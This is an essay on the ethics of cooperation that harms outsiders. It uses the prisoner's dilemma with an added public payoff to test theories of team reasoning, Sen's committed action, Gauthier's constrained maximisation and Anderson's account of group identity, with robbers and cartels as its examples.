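# When group solidarity harms outsiders: the ethics of cooperation among wrongdoers

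## What does the story of the two guilty prisoners leave out?

Harmful cooperation benefits the people who take part in it and harms others. Examples include firms that agree to fix prices and police officers who cover for a colleague's misconduct. Such cases are awkward for ethics and rational choice theory, which usually treat cooperation as an achievement because it lets people escape an outcome that would have been worse for all of them. In this section, insiders are the people who choose whether to cooperate with one another, and outsiders are the people who are affected by that choice but have no say in it.

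Much of the theory of cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The story that gave the dilemma its name is a case of harmful cooperation, since the two people who would gain by cooperating are usually described as criminals.

### The game and its origin

Police arrest two men for a robbery and put them in separate cells so they cannot talk to each other. The prosecutor lacks the evidence to convict either man of the robbery, so he makes each the same offer. If one man confesses and his partner stays silent, the man who confesses goes free and his partner gets a long sentence based on his testimony. If both confess, both go to prison but get out early. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only pursue a minor charge.

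We can score each outcome for each prisoner, with higher scores being better. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If only one confesses, he gets 4 and his silent partner gets minus 3. If both confess, each gets 1. A prisoner whose partner stays silent gets 3 by staying silent too, or 4 by confessing. If his partner confesses, he gets minus 3 by staying silent, or 1 by confessing. He does better by confessing in either case, and game theorists call such a choice dominant. His partner is in the same position, so both confess and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

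It is hard to escape the argument by changing what the prisoners know. Rasmusen (1998) points out in *Notes on the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a prisoner who learns the other's move before making his own will confess whatever that move is. The prisoners don't need to know each other's scores, either. The argument requires only that each prisoner rank confessing alone first, then mutual silence, then mutual confession, and staying silent alone last.

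Credit for the discovery usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied military strategy after the Second World War. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times. They wanted to know whether real players would settle at a Nash equilibrium, as game theory said they should. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only his own move, and the only one here is mutual confession. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners in May 1950 to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He titled his one-page handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce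 and Howard Raiffa. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether the men who supplied the payoffs or the man who supplied the story should count as the discoverer, and whether the payoffs or the story matters more.

For most purposes the payoffs matter more than the story, and any story that fits them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has one without any crime in it. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both would like two caps best of all. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. This is exactly the prisoners' problem, and no one could tell the two situations apart by looking at the players' payoffs. But if Bill and Rose solve it, they get the caps they want and nobody is worse off, whereas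 if the prisoners solve it, two robbers get away with their crime.

### Putting the public back in

Two early versions of the story treat the prisoners' guilt differently. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) quotes both. In Tucker's version, two men are charged with "a joint violation of law", but he does not say whether they did it. If only one confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one, and if neither does, both go free. In Luce and Raiffa's version, the district attorney is "certain that they are guilty" but lacks enough evidence. Neither version includes payoffs for anyone except the suspects.

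Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García call the prosecutor's role an important and neglected question. The game needs a third party to hand out the payoffs, and in the story this is the prosecutor. He is not neutral, since he bargains with each prisoner separately and is trying to get both to talk. They focus on how his offers change what the prisoners do. One can also ask how the prisoners' choices affect the people on whose behalf he is prosecuting, the victims of the robbery and the public.

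Suppose that the public suffers 10 units of harm when two guilty men go free. This covers the victims' lack of redress and the robbers' freedom to rob again. It excludes the harm from the original robbery, which has already happened and is the same in every row.

| What the prisoners do | First prisoner | Second prisoner | Public | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 3 | 3 | −10 | −4 |
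| Only the first confesses | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second confesses | −3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Both confess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For illustration only, the last column treats a unit of one party's loss as equal to a unit of another's. Nobody has a scale that measures both a year of a robber's liberty and a householder's fear of burglary. The prisoner's dilemma does not need one, because its definition compares each player's outcomes only with that player's other outcomes. The figures also understate the public's loss when only one prisoner confesses. One robber then goes free, so a stricter figure for the public would be somewhat below zero.

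If one does allow the addition, the ranking reverses. Mutual silence is the best outcome when we count only the prisoners, with a total of 6 against 2 for mutual confession, but the worst when we count everyone. Silence would still have the highest total only if the public's loss were below 4. So the example does not show that cooperation among wrongdoers is always worse on balance. If two fare dodgers cover for each other, the public's loss might well be below 4.

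A more robust point doesn't depend on adding up gains and losses. Mutual confession is usually criticized as wasteful because both prisoners would do better if both stayed silent. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no alternative is better for everybody, and mutual confession fails this test only if the two prisoners are the only people counted. Once the public is included, moving from mutual confession to mutual silence makes the public worse off, and moving to a lone confession makes the silent prisoner worse off. Mutual confession is then Pareto efficient, however small the public's loss. The prisoners still face their dilemma, since they may not care about the public, but it no longer follows that the rest of us should want them to solve it.

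The word "cooperation" makes it easier to overlook outsiders. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on a website devoted to the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, describes the cooperative move as "choosing to promote a common interest". That is accurate if "common" means common to the players. Ways of securing cooperation also leave out outsiders' interests. Rasmusen lists several ways to escape the dilemma, including the Mafia's policy of killing anyone who confessed, which he represents by subtracting 100 from the confessor's payoff. This removes the dilemma because silence becomes each prisoner's best choice whatever the other does.

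### Why a prisoner might keep silent anyway

Some people do keep silent even when talking would benefit them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered a way to describe them in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", an attack on the idea that people act only from self-interest. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he described a person's choice as possibly "a compromise among a variety of considerations", so it need not show what would be best for that person. He distinguished two ways that other people can affect a person's decisions.

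Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. With commitment, you may feel no worse for knowing about the torture, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that leaves him worse off than another he could have chosen. In this literature, "committed action" has come to mean acting on a principle or norm rather than to advance one's own welfare or preferences.

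The difference matters because sympathy changes the prisoners' payoffs, while commitment does not have to. Suppose each prisoner feels half of his partner's gains and losses as his own. If his partner is silent, silence is now worth 3 plus 1.5, or 4.5, and confession only 4 minus 1.5, or 2.5. If his partner confesses, confession is still better, at 1.5 against minus 1. Confession is therefore no longer dominant. Two friends who trust each other can both stay silent, and each does what is best for himself, given how much he cares about the other.

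A committed prisoner can keep silent even though his payoffs are unchanged. He sees that he could get 4 by informing, but he takes 3 because he believes one should not inform on a partner. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, goes further and argues that a person can have reason to follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. This matters because unselfish goals don't by themselves get anyone out of a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who each raise money for a different charity can face the same payoffs as two robbers.

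But neither notion specifies whom the prisoner cares about or which principle he acts on. If the sympathetic prisoner expects his partner to stay silent, but also feels more than one fifth of the public's loss, confessing is better for him. Similarly, a robber might confess, to his own great disadvantage, because he thinks he owes it to his victims. He would be acting from commitment as much as the man who stays silent. Sen's account explains how people can act against their own advantage, but it does not show that they will do so for the right people.

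### Rational, permitted, good

In "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'", a 2001 commentary on Sen's work, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes that committed action makes sense when people identify with a group and ask what "we" should do. The prisoners are an obvious test of this proposal, and she observes that they are presumably guilty. She allows that they have a right to stay silent, but says it would still be morally better if either or both of them confessed. The illustrative figures are consistent with this, since one confession is enough to spare the public its loss, and each of the three outcomes with a confession has a higher total than mutual silence.

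Her short remark is useful because it separates three claims that people easily confuse when they say the prisoners "should" keep silent.

The dominance argument shows that silence is not rational by the standard of each prisoner's own payoff, because each does better by confessing whatever the other does. Whether another standard of rationality favours silence has long been disputed. Even if one does, that would show only that the prisoners had served their own ends well.

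The story also leaves out that suspects are permitted to stay silent, as Anderson grants. But a right to silence only protects a suspect from being forced to speak, and people can have a right to do things they would do better not to do, such as being cruel to their relatives over dinner. The permission may also be narrower than it looks, covering a suspect's own silence but not an agreement that binds his partner to silence. Rasmusen notes that the law does not let criminals contract with each other to deny everything, because that would be obstruction of justice.

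Anderson denies the remaining claim, that silence is good. Two thoroughly selfish prisoners both confess and leave the public at 0, while two who are loyal to each other stay silent and leave it at minus 10. The selfish prisoners deserve no praise, since each only wanted a lighter sentence, but on these figures the public should hope that robbers feel no solidarity with each other.

Anderson adds industrial cartels in a footnote, and they are perhaps the better example, because hardly anyone is tempted to side with the insiders. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices up or output down. Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* uses the example of Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The two firms exploit their market power best when both charge a high price, but each can do better still by undercutting the other, so cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means cutting it. Customers want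 the firms to defect, because they pay for the cartel's profits through higher prices. Competition law also forbids the agreement outright as a conspiracy in restraint of trade, whereas each prisoner may at least choose for himself to stay silent.

### Is this moral hazard?

A group that keeps the gain and leaves outsiders with the harm may look like a case of what economists call moral hazard, which arises when someone takes risks whose losses others will bear. The term comes from insurance. A driver whose policy covers every dent has less reason to park carefully, because the insurer pays for repairs. Despite its name, the term need not imply wickedness. Writing about medical insurance in 1968, the economist Mark Pauly argued that people who use more medical care when someone else is paying are responding to a lower price in the ordinary way.

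The prisoners' silence fits this idea only partly. The core of the idea is there, since they decide and others bear the loss. But the public's loss of 10 units in the table is certain, not a risk, and the public never agreed to cover the robbers as an insurer agrees to cover a driver, nor can it raise their premium. The plainer term is an externality, an effect of a choice on someone other than the person who makes it. Rasmusen applies this word to the two players, because confession hurts the other prisoner and denial helps him. When the public is included, the same silence has both good and bad effects on others. If the partner is also silent, a prisoner's silence raises the partner's payoff by 6, from minus 3 to 3, and lowers the public's by 10.

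Moral hazard better describes the earlier stage, when the two men are deciding whether to rob anyone. A robber who thinks they will both talk if caught can expect an outcome worth 1 to him. If he is sure that both will stay silent, he can expect 3. Their loyalty is a kind of mutual insurance against punishment, and like other insurance, it makes the risk more attractive. The parallel is even closer for police officers who can count on their colleagues' silence when the city pays any compensation.

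## Do theories of rational cooperation tell the prisoners to stay silent?

According to the dominance argument, each prisoner should confess, but two prisoners who follow it get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Many philosophers and economists are suspicious of a standard of rationality that leads to this outcome, and some have tried to show that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be rational. Some argue that people can reason as members of a team. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people do better by being the kind of person who keeps mutually beneficial bargains, even when breaking them would benefit them more.

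If either approach gives innocent prisoners good enough reason to stay silent, it gives robbers good enough reason too. Suppose the police have arrested the wrong men and the prosecutor makes them the usual offer. They face the same four outcomes, with the same scores, as guilty men would. The only other thing that matters on either approach is how far the prisoners can rely on each other.

### Thinking as a team

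In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do?", given what he expects the others to do. In team reasoning, he asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does his part. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the best-known versions of team reasoning.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, separate two steps in this change of question. One step replaces the players' individual payoffs with a single payoff for the team. If we add the two prisoners' scores, the team gets 6 when both stay silent, 1 when only one confesses and 2 when both do. The other step makes the team the agent. The pair chooses among all the combinations of actions and selects silence for both, which has the highest team payoff, and each man then does his part.

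Two prisoners who care only about their combined payoff could still both confess if each decides on his own. If one stays silent, the total is 6 if the other also stays silent and 1 if he confesses. If one confesses, the total is 2 if the other also confesses and 1 if he stays silent. Each therefore does best by matching the other, so mutual confession is still a Nash equilibrium, and each will confess if he expects the other to. Prisoners who reason as a team avoid this problem because they compare the total for mutual silence, 6, directly with the total for mutual confession, 2.

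The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Gold and Sugden quote, calls any argument for cooperating here "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". On this view, if the payoffs include everything that motivates a player, a rational player must confess, and a man who stays silent must have had different payoffs. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs describe what each man wants when he regards himself as a separate agent. A man who regards himself as half of a pair may have a different goal, and he can pursue it just as rationally.

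Gold (2014) stresses in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that the team's payoff does not have to be a sum. Bacharach expected only that it would rise whenever some members did better and none did worse, and that it might reflect some idea of fairness. Many payoffs fit this description, but very few would help the public. Both prisoners prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, so every team payoff of Bacharach's kind ranks mutual silence higher, however it weighs one man against the other. A team that adds weighted scores would prefer a lone confession only if it gave one man more than six times his partner's weight. As a team, the prisoners would prefer that both confess only if they had an aim beyond their own good.

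A prisoner who settles for 3 when he could have had 4 may look like he is taking what Amartya Sen calls committed action, since he gives something up for the sake of a norm. Kevin Quinn, in *Don't Explain*, points out that on this account the group gives up nothing. Each member acts against his own preferences, but together they choose exactly what is in their interest, which matters more to outsiders than each member's sacrifice.

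### When a prisoner is unsure of his partner

So far each prisoner has known that the other thinks as a team member, but Bacharach wanted a theory for people who don't know this. He held that whether someone thinks in terms of "we" depends on how he sees the situation, and he compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A prisoner may mainly notice that both men gain from silence, or that his partner could double-cross him. Gold and Sugden report that when people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. Bacharach explained this by saying that some players see a problem "for us" and the rest see a problem "for me".

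Let w be the probability that a given prisoner thinks as a team member, and suppose that he confesses if he doesn't. Someone who does think as a team member looks for the best plan for the pair, allowing for the chance that his partner is not following any plan. If the plan is silence, there are three possibilities:

- Both men follow it, with probability w², and the total is 6.
- Exactly one follows it, with probability 2w(1 − w), and the total is 1.
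- Neither follows it, with probability (1 − w)², and the total is 2.

The expected total is therefore 6w² + 2w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)², which simplifies to 6w² − 2w + 2. A plan to confess gives 2 for certain, so silence is the better plan when w is more than one third. A plan for only one of them to stay silent gives 2 − w, so it is never worth adopting.

The threshold exists because this pair's combined payoff is lower when only one prisoner confesses (1) than when both do (2). With some other payoffs, there is no threshold. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, use a well-known version in which a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0, while mutual defection gives each player 1. The pair then gets a total of 5 if one player defects and 2 if both do, so a team reasoner should cooperate even if he is certain that the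 other player will not.

None of these formulas has a term for the public. If the public loses 10 when both robbers stay silent, as in the earlier illustration, its expected loss under the plan of silence is 10w². This loss grows as the robbers become better able to count on each other, from about 1.1 at the threshold to 2.5 when w is one half and the full 10 when they can count on each other completely.

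The plan can also be bad for the prisoner who follows it. A prisoner who stays silent gets 3 with probability w and minus 3 otherwise, so he expects 6w − 3. When w is one half, he expects zero, but confessing would have guaranteed him at least 1. For any w between one third and two thirds, silence is the right plan for the pair, yet the silent prisoner expects less than he could have secured alone. Bacharach accepted this because a team member judges his action by the team's payoff, but Sugden did not accept it.

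### Sugden's conditions

In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden 2014), the members of a team try to benefit every member, and nobody has to lose for the total to rise. Sugden measures benefit against the highest payoff a player can guarantee himself whatever the others do. A prisoner who confesses gets at least 1, while one who stays silent may get minus 3, so each prisoner's guarantee is 1. A practice is mutually beneficial between two players only if it gives each of them more than his guarantee. Mutual silence, which gives each prisoner 3, is the only outcome that meets this condition.

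Sugden also requires assurance: a player does his part only if he has reason to believe that the other reasons in the same cooperative way and will do his part too. Sugden compares this to a contract that comes into force once both parties have signed. Past experience can supply the assurance. Two robbers who have sat through several interrogations together without talking have plenty of that experience, while two innocent men whom the police picked up by mistake may never have met. The condition may therefore favour the guilty, since they are more likely to have a history together.

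Larger groups have to meet a further condition, which Sugden illustrates with three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Digging a way out takes effort equivalent to 6 units, split among those who dig, and getting out is worth 4 units to each driver. If two dig while the third waits, each digger gains 1 and the idler gains 4. All three gain, but Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because the diggers would have gained their 1 without the idler. His condition therefore excludes a member who benefits without contributing, but he has no matching condition for outsiders who lose by the group's success. He also deliberately leaves open how fairly the members should share the gains.

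### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier keeps the individual as the agent. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1992; first published 1986) defends the traditional view of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. If being rational means doing as well as one can for oneself, Gauthier has to explain how it can be rational to accept such a constraint. He does so by asking which disposition most benefits the person who has it before asking which action benefits them most.

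A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself given what others are doing. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who share his disposition and looks after himself when dealing with anyone else. Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives a person the highest utility he can realistically attain in dealing with others. Two straightforward maximisers in the cells both confess and get 1 each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other stay silent and get 3 each.

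Recognition is the weak point of Gauthier's argument, which assumes only that people can partly see through one another. We can use the prisoners' scores to work out how accurately they must judge each other. Suppose that half of all robbers are constrained, that two constrained robbers recognise each other with probability p, and that a constrained robber wrongly trusts a straightforward one with probability q. Compared with mutual confession, a constrained robber gains 2 when recognition succeeds and loses 4 when he wrongly trusts his partner, so his expected score is 1 + p − 2q. A straightforward robber gains 3 each time he fools a constrained one, so his expected score is 1 + 1.5q. The constrained robber does better if p is more than 3.5 times q. For example, if constrained robbers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, they do better as long as they wrongly trust straightforward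 robbers less than about 23 per cent of the time.

Strangers might find that hard, but it should be easier for gang members who grew up on the same street or sales managers who have met at trade fairs for twenty years. Gauthier's disposition may therefore be especially advantageous in the settings where conspiracies form.

The main dispute about Gauthier's theory is whether a constrained prisoner who is sure of his partner's silence should still confess, since confessing would raise his own score from 3 to 4. On the standard view, an action is rational only if it is itself the best one available, so he should confess. Gauthier held that an action can be rational because it carries out an intention that it was best to form. Neither answer specially protects the public, because if Gauthier is wrong, his argument for keeping bargains fails for honest traders as well as for robbers.

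According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dilemma became central to Gauthier's moral philosophy because of cases where each party gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as he loses by his own. The prisoners meet this condition when both stay silent, since each then loses 1 by his own silence and gains 6 from his partner's. If his partner is going to confess, a prisoner who stays silent loses 4 and his partner gains only 3. It is understandable to find a moral idea in this exchange of favours, but the comparison covers only the two prisoners.

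### Does Gauthier's proviso protect the public?

Gauthier's theory does include a proviso that could protect outsiders. According to Wikipedia's article *Morals by Agreement*, he adapted it from John Locke, and it forbids people to better their own position through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than they would have been without the interaction. The proviso is meant to stop people from bringing gains from exploitation into a bargain, and it clearly rules out robbery.

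Whether the proviso rules out keeping silent about a robbery depends on what we compare the silence with. If we start the comparison at the interrogation, the alternative is that the prisoner has no dealings with the prosecutor. The prosecutor would then have no testimony from him, and the victims would be no better or worse off than if he stayed silent. His silence withholds a remedy but doesn't worsen anyone's position, so it satisfies the proviso.

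The comparison could instead start before the robbery. If the robbers had never had any dealings with their victims, the victims would still have their money. Robbing people and then keeping quiet leaves the victims worse off and the robbers better off, which the proviso forbids. This comparison usefully separates guilty prisoners from innocent ones, who took nothing. But it seems to condemn the robbery and the keeping of the money more than the silence. It doesn't settle whether a robber who has paid everything back may still refuse to inform on his partner.

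We can't choose between these comparisons from the figures alone. If we add 10 to the public's score in every outcome, mutual silence gives the public 0 and any confession gives it 10. The prisoners' choices and the public's ranking of the outcomes stay the same, but what looked like a loss to the public now looks like a benefit it failed to receive.

Taken literally, the baseline of no interaction permits even cartels, which seem easier to rule out because buyers pay more. Suppose a drink is worth 5 to a customer and costs 2 when firms compete or 3 when they fix the price. The customer comes out 3 ahead under competition and 2 ahead under the cartel, so the cartel leaves him 1 worse off than competition would. But if he had no dealings with these firms, he would have no drink and be 0 ahead, so he is still better off with the cartel than with no interaction.

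The obvious repair is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the insiders' cooperation. The firms would have competed without their agreement, so the cartel makes buyers worse off. Both robbers would have confessed if they had not been loyal to each other, so by this test their silence worsens the public's position. I think most people have this comparison in mind when they object to harmful cooperation. But it also applies to cooperation that almost nobody objects to. Two small shops that share a delivery van may win customers that a third shop would have kept if the two had continued to work separately. They have improved their position by worsening a rival's, yet most of us would call this fair competition.

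One could then say that outsiders are protected only against losing what they are entitled to. Buyers are perhaps entitled to a price that nobody has rigged, but the third shop is not entitled to its customers. That would give sensible verdicts, but deciding what people are entitled to requires moral judgements, and Gauthier wanted to derive morality from non-moral premises.

Sugden's benchmark raises the same problem. He allows that what a player can guarantee himself may mean either what he can get by any means or what he can get within rules that already specify what people may rightfully do. On the first reading, an outsider who has no move is guaranteed only the worst that the insiders can do to him. If the robbers could hurt the public by 20, leaving it at minus 10 would count as an improvement on its benchmark. On the second reading, the rules can exclude such treatment, but then the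 moral objection to it comes from the rules rather than from the benchmark.

### Is it an objection that the theories justify too much?

Defenders of team reasoning can answer that they were never trying to justify anything morally. Bacharach claimed that if someone identifies with a group and wants to maximize its payoff, it is rational for him to do his part. As Gold and Sugden make clear, he did not claim that anyone ought to identify with a particular group or want a particular payoff. Gold adds that Bacharach hoped to explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause, which he could do without endorsing the cause.

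This seems to me a good but incomplete answer. Robbers do sometimes cover for each other, and a theory of cooperation that couldn't account for this would be worse. Gold and Colman also warn that taking the team's goals from morality would turn a theory of rational choice into a theory of moral choice, which many of its proponents don't intend.

However, Schinner (2024) observes in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning* that defection is rational for someone who asks "What should I do?" and cooperation is rational for someone who asks "What should we do?", and that nobody has yet explained why a person should ask the second question. Gold and Colman doubt that instrumental reasoning, which takes a person's goals as given, could ever explain this, because it already presupposes an agent with goals. So the theory of team reasoning gives a prisoner no guidance on whether to think of himself as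 his partner's teammate. A defence of team thinking in the New Statesman (2020) leaves the question of when each form of reasoning should prevail to moral theory.

The theory also becomes harder to treat as good news about cooperation. Gold and Sugden hope that better understanding what makes people cooperate could help us encourage it, for example in voting, fund-raising and cutting the use of carbon fuels. In those examples, the people who cooperate are largely the people who benefit. But a gang leader could use the same knowledge to make his men think of themselves as "we".

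Gauthier cannot easily claim to be explaining only rationality and not morality. In an essay on his contractarian morality, Margaret Moore quotes his claim that morality follows from "the non-moral premises of rational choice" as a limit on what it is rational to do. If so, a rational constraint that keeps robbers loyal to each other may be part of morality, and only something like the proviso can exclude it. Gold and Colman describe how Gauthier restated his view in 2013. He contrasted maximising one's own payoff with what he called Pareto-optimisation, which he said rationality requires whenever several people interact. He argued that this requirement would pass a contractarian test and belongs to "social morality", but admitted that he had no argument that social morality is part of instrumental rationality. The prisoners' case raises a further problem, because whether mutual confession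 is Pareto efficient depends on who counts, and the requirement does not by itself settle that.

Sugden has also moved towards morality. *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2023) discusses a principle he proposed in 2018 as a moral rule that citizens could agree to uphold. Under this principle, someone who enters an interaction voluntarily should behave so that "the other participants are able to satisfy normal expectations" about what they will get from it, as long as the others do likewise. The principle doesn't apply to the prosecutor's game taken alone, because the prisoners did not choose to play it. But they joined the robbery voluntarily, and if robbers normally expect silence from a partner, the principle seems to require it. The principle fits a cartel even better, since each firm joins freely and expects the others to hold the price.

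Sugden could reply that householders and people who buy soft drinks are among the citizens who have to agree on the rule, and that they would hardly accept a version that covered conspiracies against them. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on who helps choose the rule, because the rule itself mentions only the participants in the interaction.

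## Can identifying with a wider group correct the problem?

Robbers who think of themselves as a pair will stay silent, and theories of team reasoning give them no reason to identify with a larger group. One remedy is to enlarge the team to include everyone their silence affects. When the robbers asked what "we" should do, they would then count the victims' losses alongside their own prison sentences. Elizabeth Anderson proposed something like this in her 2001 commentary on Sen. She accepts that people can rationally act as members of a group, and then asks which groups it is rational to act with.

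### Reasons that everyone in the group could share

Anderson agreed with Sen that committed action can get people out of a prisoner's dilemma. But according to Pauer-Studer's *Identity, Commitment, and Morality* (2006), she objected that Sen had not offered a conception of rationality that makes sense of such action. Her own conception starts from the commitment people make when they act together as a single body. She argues that each of them commits to acting only on reasons that all the members could accept as reasons for all of them, a test philosophers call universalisation.

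The test doesn't require everyone to do the same thing. In Schinner's example, a musician wants to miss a rehearsal of the local wind band for a friend's birthday party. If the band could tolerate every member doing this once in a while, her reason passes the test and she may go.

Anderson uses voting to show how individual maximising fails the test. A party's supporters all want their candidate to win, but voting costs each of them some time and perhaps a bus fare, and one vote makes practically no difference to the result. A supporter who compares the cost to her with the effect of her own vote will stay at home, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody votes and the candidate loses. Generosity doesn't help, because a supporter who cares about thousands of others still does nothing for them by casting a vote that changes nothing. (If her vote had even a tiny chance of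 deciding the election, a sufficiently generous voter might have reason enough to turn out, so the example works best if the effect really is nil.)

Party members therefore could not let everyone use "my vote makes no difference" as a reason not to vote, since acting on it would defeat their shared purpose. They could accept severe illness as a reason, because few supporters are seriously ill on election day and the party can excuse all of them without losing the election.

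Anderson argues that which principle of choice is rational depends on how a person sees herself. Maximising her own payoff is rational if she regards herself as an independent agent, and universalisation is rational if she regards herself as a member of a group. Anderson uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's term "practical identity" for a description under which a person values herself and from which she draws reasons to act. The labels other people apply to her may not match this identity. A man whom the police list as a gang member, for example, may feel no tie to the gang.

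If identity comes before principle, one objection to team reasoning fails. The objection is that it can't be rational to join a team that will ask you to take 3 when you could have 4. A sceptic who says this is applying the independent agent's principle, and so has already assumed that you are an independent agent. Schinner finds this reply convincing, but adds that it doesn't show why anyone should think of herself as a team member. Anderson claims only "a rational permission to identify with others".

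Anderson also lets people identify with each other on easy terms. Sugden lets a person hold back until she has good reason to expect the others to do their part. Anderson thinks it is enough if everyone knows that everyone is willing, and that even without this knowledge it can make sense to trust the others. Two robbers in separate cells may therefore identify with each other. Once they do, they cannot share the reason "I'll confess, because I get a shorter sentence whatever he does", since both would be worse off if both acted on it.

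### Which "we"?

Anderson needs a way to tell the robbers that they have identified with the wrong group, or with too small a group. She rejects two simple views of how people and groups are related. Economists often suppose that a person already has a complete set of interests before deciding which groups to join. Someone with the opposite view might say that a person should simply act on whatever identity her group gives her. Anderson's discussion of women's position in the family shows what is wrong with both views.

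Many women, as she describes them, make their choices as committed wives and mothers. If a family can move to a city where the husband's prospects improve by 5 units, but the wife gives up her job and loses 3, the family gains 2 in total. A wife who asks only what is best for "us" will therefore agree to go, and she may agree to later moves for the same reason. Her loyalty to the family harms her, even though nobody outside the family loses anything.

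Sugden's requirement that every member benefit would rule out the first of these moves. It protects her less well afterwards, because he measures benefit against what she could guarantee herself, which is less once she has no job to fall back on. An arrangement she could once have refused may then meet his requirement.

Anderson says it would often be morally better if women could see themselves as rational egoists, because egoism offers a way out of oppressive commitments. But she doesn't think egoism is a good general policy for women, because many are not in a position to bargain and much of what they want concerns other people's welfare. A woman can lose out whether she maximises her own expected payoff or does her part in the family's plan.

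Anderson's solution is that people become individuals by belonging to several groups. A woman with a family, a job, a trade union and a circle of friends faces competing claims on her time, and no single group can settle them for her. In deciding between them, she comes to see herself as entitled to set her own priorities. This reverses the economist's order, in which the individual comes first and the memberships later. It also explains how uncritical identification can be irrational, since a wife who lets her family decide everything ignores claims that she herself recognises, including her own.

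The same would be true of a robber who is also a neighbour and a father. It is less clear what Anderson can say to a man who has known only the gang, because on her account he has had little chance to become an individual who could judge it.

Anderson recommends settling conflicts between groups by looking for a standpoint that includes all of them. People start with fairly narrow identities and move to wider ones when they run into problems they can't solve from the narrow ones. The widest identity is membership in a community of all human beings, which she compares to Kant's kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members live under laws that each of them could have made. A reason that is acceptable in this community is one that everyone could share, and for a Kantian that makes it a moral reason. Anderson thinks rationality and morality meet at this point. A robber who identifies with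 his partner has reason to keep silent, but if he identifies with his fellow citizens or with humanity, he may have reason to confess.

### Adding up the scores for a wider team

Whether a robber should confess depends on which team he identifies with. Counting the public's loss of 10 cuts the total for mutual silence from 6 to minus 4, which is below the totals for one confession or two. A member of the smaller team should therefore stay silent and a member of the larger one should confess, and both would be reasoning correctly.

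If the public's loss when both robbers stay silent, h, is less than 4, silence still has the highest total, but only if each robber can rely on the other. Let w be the probability that each robber follows a plan of silence. The larger team's expected total is then (6 − h)w² − 2w + 2, which exceeds the total of 2 from both confessing only if w is greater than 2/(6 − h).

| Public's loss if both stay silent (h) | Team's total if both stay silent | How reliable each robber must be for silence to be the better plan |
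|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | more than 33% |
| 1 | 5 | more than 40% |
| 2 | 4 | more than 50% |
| 3 | 3 | more than 67% |
| 4 | 2 | never the better plan |
| 10 | −4 | never the better plan |

Even a small public loss weakens the case for silence. A robber whose partner is 45 per cent reliable should stay silent if he thinks only of the pair. If he also counts the public's loss, he should still stay silent when that loss is 1, but not when it is 2.

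The pair can choose silence without weighing one man's losses against the other's. Once the public joins the team, somebody loses whichever outcome they choose, so they need a way of weighing the losses, and identifying with a wider group doesn't by itself provide one. Suppose a robber does think of the public as part of "us" but gives its losses only a third of the weight he gives his partner's. With a public loss of 10, mutual silence is then worth about 2.7 to the team as he sees it, and mutual confession is worth 2, so he stays silent. He would confess only if he gave the public at least 40 per cent of an insider's weight.

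Anderson is also not quite looking for the highest total. Schinner suggests that Anderson's test is compatible with the economists' sums, since the members of a group might all agree to maximise its total payoff. But they might also refuse. If the public loses 3, silence gives the higher total, but a householder could reasonably object to a general rule that people may conceal their crimes whenever they gain more than their victims lose. On Anderson's test, the threshold of 4 would matter only if the householders had agreed to go by totals.

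### Why should a robber identify with humanity?

Anderson admits that she has "no argument that would show" that rationality requires a person to identify with all of humanity, so she appeals to experience. Some problems, she says, "can only be solved within a global system of cooperation", and people discover this by failing to solve them in smaller groups. Schinner objects that this leads back into the prisoner's dilemma. Whether or not everyone else identifies with humanity, each person does better by not doing so, while still benefiting from any cooperation among the others.

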